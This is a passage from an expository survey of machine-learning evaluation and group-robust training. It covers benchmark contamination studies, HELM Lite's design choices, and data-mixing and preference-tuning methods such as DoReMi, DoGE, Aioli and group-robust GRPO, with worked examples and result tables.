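Average accuracy can also mislead when questions differ in difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) analysed 25 popular benchmarks in seven domains and found that the mix of easy and hard questions often differed from the mix a user might care about. This mismatch is a subpopulation shift, with levels of difficulty as the groups. Two models can be nearly tied on a benchmark of mostly easy questions and far apart on harder ones. An evaluator can reduce the problem by reporting accuracy at each level of difficulty, without needing altered questions or data on who wrote them.

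### Test questions in the training data

All these comparisons assume that the test questions are new to the model. If a model has trained on them, a high score may come from memory, and the distinction between ID and OOD breaks down. Let c be the share of the questions that the model has seen, m its accuracy on those and a its accuracy on new ones. Then

Score = c × m + (1 − c) × a

Suppose a model has seen 30% of the questions and gets 95% of those right, but only 60% of the others. It scores 70.5% overall and ranks above a model that has seen none of the questions and gets 68% right. On new questions, the second model is 8 points better.

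Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, took this to its extreme. They trained small versions of BART, T5 and GPT-2, all with fewer than 250 million parameters, directly on HELM Lite's public test sets. In one experiment, each model trained on nine of what they counted as ten scenarios, and the tenth remained unseen. With OpenBookQA as the unseen scenario, a BART model with 69 million parameters compared with the best models on the leaderboard of 1 May 2025 as follows:

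| Scenario | Best on the leaderboard | Small BART | In BART's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80.9% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 88.5% | yes |
| MedQA | 86.3% (GPT-4o) | 86.5% | yes |
| LegalBench | 75.7% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 99.5% | yes |
| GSM8K | 95.6% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 98.0% | yes |
| OpenBookQA | 97.2% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.0% | no |

BART beat the leaders on all nine scenarios it had trained on. It scored zero on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing would do better, so it probably did not produce answers in the right form. In another experiment, the same kind of model, trained only on MMLU's test set, scored 89.7% on MMLU and below 3% on everything else.

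Hasan and colleagues acknowledged that this was a deliberate worst case. Their experiment shows that accuracy on nine varied scenarios need not predict accuracy on a tenth. It is not evidence that any company has cheated, and it does not measure how much accidental leakage raises the scores of large models. The studies behind accuracy on the line compared models trained on data separate from the test data, so their results do not cover a model that has memorized the test.

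Leakage can occur even if a model never trains on the exact test questions. Liang and colleagues warned in 2022 that training on other data from the same source could also compromise HELM's few-shot tests. Image research has a similar problem with pretrained networks. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that the standard definition of the task requires an unseen test domain but does not address pretrained weights, which may contain information about that domain. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* asks whether recent gains come from better methods or just from stronger pretraining. CLIP's success on sketches had raised the same doubt in 2021.

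Altering questions is one way to look for memorization, since a model that has memorized a question may fail when the wording changes. In the 2025 experiment with reworded benchmarks, models tended to do better on the original questions when the benchmark was older, as one would expect from leakage, but the relation was not statistically significant. New questions are a stronger check, but *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) points out that replacing them regularly costs money and makes scores from different years harder to compare.

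### The case for the cut

The best defence of HELM Lite is that most readers of a leaderboard want to know which model to try first, and a ranking is enough for that. Simple perturbations rarely changed the ranking by much in 2022, and a metric that nearly repeats another takes up time and space that a new test could use. Liang and colleagues used that time and space to add tests in medicine, law and translation, where a model's accuracy was less well known than its response to typos.

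For 1,000 questions, HELM Lite needs 1,000 queries, while HELM Classic could require up to 15,000. HELM Classic could use five versions of each question (the original, one with typos, and one each for changes of dialect, gender and names), each with three sets of prompt examples. Saturation strengthens the argument for dropping the altered versions, because a test on which every model loses about one point can't help anyone choose between models.

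This is a good reason to stop testing every model and scenario with typos, but a weaker reason to stop measuring the drop altogether, because a small sample would be enough. An evaluator could add typos to 200 questions per scenario that a model had answered correctly, which would increase HELM Lite's queries by a fifth. If the model then got 10% of them wrong, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way. That is too imprecise to rank similar models, but it would clearly reveal a loss as large as TNLG v2's on NarrativeQA.

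Saving queries is a weak justification for dropping the comparison of groups in CivilComments. HELM Lite would have had to run one more scenario to keep the dataset, but calculating each group's accuracy takes no more queries than calculating the average.

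## Group DRO in the training of language models

Liang's lab tried worst-group optimization on language models as early as 2019. By the time HELM Lite dropped its group comparisons in December 2023, researchers were using it to train language models.

*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) starts by describing a case where extra training data made a model worse. The measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per word, which is low when a model predicts a text well. A model trained only on reviews from the website Yelp had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When the researchers kept the same number of review sentences but added nine news sentences for each one, perplexity on new reviews rose to 43. Reviews then made up a tenth of the data, so standard training gave them little weight.

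### Hard topics and badly learned topics

Protecting every subset of the sentences, as in the 2018 work on unlabelled groups, did not help. The worst subset could consist of garbled sentences, and perplexity on the reviews rose above 80. Oren and colleagues therefore allowed only the mix of topics to change. A clustering algorithm sorted the training sentences into ten topics by their words, so nobody had to label them. They then trained the model for the worst mixture in which no topic exceeds 1/α times its share of the training data.

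Suppose that three topics make up 10%, 20% and 70% of the data, that the first has the highest loss and the third the lowest, and that α is 0.2. Each topic's weight can then be at most five times its share of the data. The worst mixture gives the first topic 50%, its maximum, and the second the remaining 50%. But in group DRO, the worst mixture can put all its weight on one group, however small.

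The choice of loss mattered too. News is harder to predict than reviews, even for an ideal model, because its wording varies more. Imagine a model with a loss of 5.1 on news, where the lowest achievable loss is 5.0, and 3.8 on reviews, where it is 3.0. Worst-case training on the raw loss would concentrate on news, where there is almost nothing left to gain. Oren and colleagues therefore subtracted a baseline:

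baselined loss = log p(x | z) − log p_θ(x)

Here p(x | z) is the true probability of sentence x within topic z, and p_θ(x) is the probability the model gives it. In the example, the baselined loss is 0.1 for news and 0.8 for reviews, so training focuses on the reviews. Since the true probabilities are unknown, the researchers estimated the baseline with a simple model for each topic that predicts each word from the one before it. These models overestimate the lowest achievable loss, but this is not a problem if the error is about the same for every topic.

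When reviews made up 10% of the training data, the method lowered perplexity on them by 5.5 points compared with standard training. It also lowered perplexity by about 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. Without the baseline, training concentrated almost entirely on news. The method did worse than standard training when there was little to protect against. With α at 0.2, its most cautious setting, a model trained only on Yelp reviews did about 2 points worse than one trained normally.

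An algorithm found the ten topics that served as groups, and the main test used text that was rare in training. The results therefore show how well the method protected a minority, but they don't include a score for the worst-performing topic.

### DoReMi, step by step

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) used group DRO to decide how much of each kind of text a large language model should train on. Xie, who had worked on WILDS and HELM, was an intern at Google DeepMind at the time, and Liang was a coauthor. The groups were domains, or sources of text. The Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes, has 22 domains, including Wikipedia, the code site GitHub and a large sample of web pages called Pile-CC. Its makers had set each domain's share by judgement.

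The method has four steps:

1. Train a small reference model in the usual way, on the default mixture. It shows how well a model of this size can learn each domain.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO. The quantity to minimize is the worst excess loss, which is how far the proxy's loss on a domain exceeds that of the reference model.
3. Average the domain weights over all the steps of the proxy's training.
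4. Draw a new training set with these average weights, and train the large model on it in the usual way.

Excess loss serves the same purpose as the baselined loss of 2019. A domain gets more weight if the reference model has learned it and the proxy has not. Text that neither model can predict has high loss but little excess loss.

Each update multiplies a domain's weight by e^λ, where λ is its excess loss, and rescales the weights as in the 2019 algorithm. It also mixes in a thousandth of the uniform distribution, so that no weight can reach zero. With three invented domains that start with equal weights, one update looks like this:

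| Domain | Proxy's loss | Reference model's loss | Excess loss λ | Old weight × e^λ | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.333 × 1.649 = 0.550 | 41.5% |
| Books | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.333 × 1.221 = 0.407 | 30.7% |
| Code | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.333 × 1.105 = 0.368 | 27.8% |

Web pages gain the most, although the proxy's loss is higher on books. If the algorithm had used the raw losses instead, books would have jumped to 57% and code would have dropped to 8%. (The real algorithm calculates the excess for each token and counts negative values as zero, which the example leaves out.)

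Xie and colleagues trained a reference model and a proxy model with 280 million parameters each, and then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the resulting data mixture. The new mixture raised the share of Pile-CC from 11% to 61% and cut that of arXiv papers from 10.5% to 0.4%. On five tasks, mostly question answering, the large model's average accuracy was 6.5 points higher than with the default mixture. It reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% of the computation of a full training run, so matching the default model took a little under half the computation of that run in total.

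DoReMi's results were less striking on a second collection of text, which had only eight domains. The first round did no better than equal weights. After a second round, which used the first round's weights to train a new reference model, accuracy was comparable to that of a mixture tuned on the test tasks.

### From the worst domain to the average

The 2019 work used DRO to produce a robust model. DoReMi also trains a model with DRO, but discards it and keeps only the domain weights. Xie and colleagues wrote that earlier methods had aimed at robust models, whereas "we use DRO to optimize the data for training larger models more efficiently". They mainly report average accuracy and training speed.

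Some of the older motive remained. A developer of a general-purpose model does not know what people will use it for, and a mixture that works for every domain is a hedge against that uncertainty. The paper also reports a worst-domain result. The figures below are log-perplexities, for which lower is better:

| Model | Worst domain | Average over domains | Domains better than the default |
|---|---|---|---|
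| 8 billion parameters, default mixture | 1.71 | 1.64 | – |
| 8 billion, DoReMi mixture | 1.46 | 1.40 | 22 of 22 |
| 1 billion, default mixture | 1.94 | 1.87 | – |
| 1 billion, DoReMi mixture | 1.92 | 1.83 | 19 of 22 |
| 1 billion, proxy trained with group DRO | 2.11 | 2.02 | 0 of 22 |

The large model improved on every domain, including those that had lost most of their share of the training data. Xie and colleagues suggested that very easy domains and nearly random ones need few examples, and that learning from the other domains carries over to them. The worst domain improved by 0.25 and the average by 0.24, so DoReMi hardly narrowed the gap between them.

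The last row is a poor result for group DRO as a training method. The proxy with a billion parameters did worse than standard training on every domain, including the worst. A proxy with 280 million parameters had beaten standard training on 19 of the 22. Vanishing losses, which had made group DRO fail on photographs of celebrities, cannot be the cause, because a log loss of about 2 leaves plenty to reweight. Xie and colleagues suspected the problem was that the proxy uses the weights to scale the loss on each example rather than to change how often it trains on each domain.

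The DoReMi paper also says DRO should be good for fairness and cites the 2018 study of users who leave a service. But the domains in The Pile are sources of text, not groups of people. A dialect scattered across millions of web pages has no weight of its own, so DoReMi cannot raise its share within Pile-CC.

### Other ways to choose a mixture

Most later comparisons judged DoReMi by average performance, and it often did badly. In *DoGE*, Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2023) argued that minimizing the worst gap to a reference model is the wrong target if the goal is a low average loss, because it rewards the proxy for imitating the reference model. Their method gives more weight to a domain if a training step on it also lowers the loss on the others.

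DoReMi and DoGE were both tested on SlimPajama, which has seven domains. When the small proxy models trained for 10,000 steps, DoReMi's mixture led to slightly lower accuracy on reasoning tasks than equal weights. With 50,000 steps, it beat equal weights on most of the six tasks but still lost to DoGE on five. The longer run also changed each domain's weight by an average of 0.08, more than half the average weight of 0.14. A developer who trains the proxy for a different length of time may therefore get quite a different mixture.

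The most serious failure came from NVIDIA, because its researchers worked at the same scale as the original. Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Data Everywhere*, trained models with 8 billion parameters on mixtures from several methods:

| Mixture | English, average of six tasks | Multilingual reasoning (XCOPA) | Multilingual questions (TyDiQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen | 65.9 | – | – |
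| In proportion to a power of each source's size | – | 58.1 | 17.9 |
| UniMax | 67.1 | 58.2 | 18.1 |
| DoReMi | 65.6 | 57.7 | 15.8 |

UniMax needs no extra models. It spreads the weight as evenly as possible while limiting how often the same text is repeated in training. DoReMi came last in every column, though only narrowly in two. It tended to put most of the weight on a single source. For program code, it put more than 80% on one programming language out of 43, and Parmar and colleagues did not train a model on that mixture.

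Such concentration may also explain DoReMi's success on The Pile. In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained billion-parameter models on several mixtures and averaged their scores on 14 tasks. The default mixture scored 45.1 and DoReMi's scored 46.8, but training only on Pile-CC, which consists of web pages, also scored 46.8 without any worst-case optimization. RegMix's mixture scored 47.3. The method trains hundreds of tiny models on random mixtures and predicts the best mixture from their results, using about a tenth of DoReMi's compute. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison may be unfair to DoReMi. They rescaled its published weights instead of running the method again, because 5 of the 22 domains were no longer available for copyright reasons.

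Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, looked for a common cause. They compared DoReMi and other methods with equal weights on six combinations of sources, using average perplexity. No earlier method beat equal weights every time. DoReMi was 0.2 to 0.4 points better on three combinations but 0.7, 5.3 and 6.9 points worse on the others. The researchers then wrote the competing update rules in a common form, in which the next loss on domain i is

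Lᵢ(next) = Lᵢ(now) − b · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ pⱼ

where pⱼ is the weight of domain j, b is a scaling factor and Aᵢⱼ measures how much training on domain j lowers the loss on domain i. In DoReMi's version, Aᵢⱼ is zero whenever i and j differ. Its updates therefore ignore any benefit that one domain brings to another, even though such benefits were the proposed reason why the 8-billion-parameter model improved on domains with less data. Aioli estimates the whole matrix A during training and beat equal weights on all six combinations, by an average of 0.27 points.

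The models in this test had only 160 million parameters, and in five of the six cases they trained on about 80 million tokens, less than a thousandth as many as the original DoReMi models. The large losses may not occur at full scale, but the analysis of the update rule doesn't depend on scale.

Xie and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They reported that a larger proxy, with a billion parameters, gave more weight to a different collection of web text than to Pile-CC, and took this to mean that several quite different mixtures may work well. The larger proxy's mixture still improved the large model on all 22 domains and let it match the default model almost twice as fast. This is a fair answer to the charge of instability, at least on The Pile, but it does not explain the poor results on NVIDIA's data.

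Research on data mixtures has since moved away from optimizing for the worst case. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that DoReMi uses 87 times as much computation as its own method, and again finds that DoReMi's weights oscillate during training. *Olmix* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford and the University of Washington, reports that there is still no consensus on how to design a data-mixing method. In its tests, however, mixing improved results on downstream tasks by 11.6% over training without it.

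### Groups of people in preference tuning

After pretraining, developers tune a language model on human preferences. Labelers see two answers to a prompt and pick the one they prefer, and the model learns to favour similar answers. If 80% of the labelers have similar preferences, training on the average serves them and may ignore the rest.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, brought group DRO to this stage. Their groups are groups of labelers, defined for example by country or demographic background. They built on direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model to score answers. Let h be the amount by which tuning has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer more than that of the rejected one. The objective is

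min over models of max over groups g of E[−log σ(β · h)]

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), β is a constant, and the average runs over the comparisons from group g. The researchers adjusted the group weights much as in the 2019 algorithm. They proved that the problem has a stable solution if training changes only the model's last layer.

The method improved results for the worst-performing groups and reduced the differences in loss between groups, compared with ordinary preference tuning, on a dataset of opinions from around the world. This work is closer to the concerns of 2018 than the other language model work described here, because its groups consist of people.

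One drawback is that the model receives the group's identity as part of the prompt, so a developer has to know each user's group, whereas group DRO on photographs needed group labels only for training and tuning. The objective also has no baseline to account for differences in the lowest loss each group can reach. If the members of one group agree on 90% of comparisons, that loss is about 0.33, but for an evenly split group it is 0.69. The divided group may therefore keep a high weight even when the model can do no better for it, the same problem that Oren and colleagues had with news.

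Ramesh and colleagues cite two earlier attempts to build robustness into the reward instead. One weighted the topics "helpful" and "harmless" differently when training a reward model. The other trained a separate reward model for each subpopulation and then tuned the language model for the worst-off subpopulation.

### Difficulty and tasks in reinforcement learning

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models to reason, rewarding them for correct answers in mathematics and similar subjects. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which "group" means several answers to the same question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is right, it gets a value of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, and the model learns to produce more answers like the right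 one. If all four are right or all are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent, combines GRPO with group DRO. It groups questions by difficulty, measured by how often the model has recently solved each one, so questions change groups as the model improves. One version gives more weight to groups with a high loss. Another leaves the weights unchanged and varies the number of attempts the model makes at each question, while keeping the average the same. In theory, a group whose training signal has four times the variance should get twice as many attempts.

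Panaganti and colleagues mainly report averages. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the share of questions with at least one right answer in eight attempts rose from 62.0% to 67.6% with the first version and 67.8% with the second. A worst-group score would mean little here, because the lowest group by definition contains the questions that the model rarely solves. In a small side study on a mathematics benchmark, however, worst-group accuracy rose from 33.9% with GRPO to 39.6%. In effect, the method uses worst-case training to find the questions a model can learn most from, much as DoReMi does with domains.

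Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, kept the original aim. Their groups are tasks, such as number puzzles, logic puzzles and questions about science, and they want a single model that does reasonably well on all of them. They found three obstacles to using group DRO here:

- The GRPO loss can be zero both for a task the model has mastered and for one it always fails, so it cannot show which task is worst. The researchers used the rewards themselves to set the weights.
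- Pure worst-case training put nearly all the weight on one task at a time and neglected the rest. They therefore also took into account how fast each task was improving.
- Some tasks have many more questions that teach the model nothing, so a task with a high weight may still contribute little. They filled each batch in such a way that the useful questions matched the intended weights.

The first obstacle resembles the vanishing losses of 2019, except that in GRPO the signal disappears when the model fails completely as well as when it succeeds completely. Panaganti and colleagues set their weights by a loss of this kind, so the obstacle seems to apply to their method too. However, they report that the weights did follow the questions at the edge of the model's ability.

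Ramesh and colleagues' main result is an improvement in worst-task accuracy of 16 to 28 points over standard GRPO and 6 points over DAPO, a refined version of GRPO. Average accuracy remained competitive. With three tasks, the method needed half as many training steps to reach 50% accuracy on the worst one. HELM Capabilities, which covers similar skills, instead ranks models by their mean score.

The remedy for neglected tasks adjusts weights in the opposite direction to excess loss. Between two tasks with equally low rewards, it gives more weight to the one that has stopped improving. That is sensible if the task stalled because it got too little training, but the extra weight is wasted if the model has reached its limit on that task. DoReMi would instead reduce the weight of a domain on which the proxy had caught up with its reference model.
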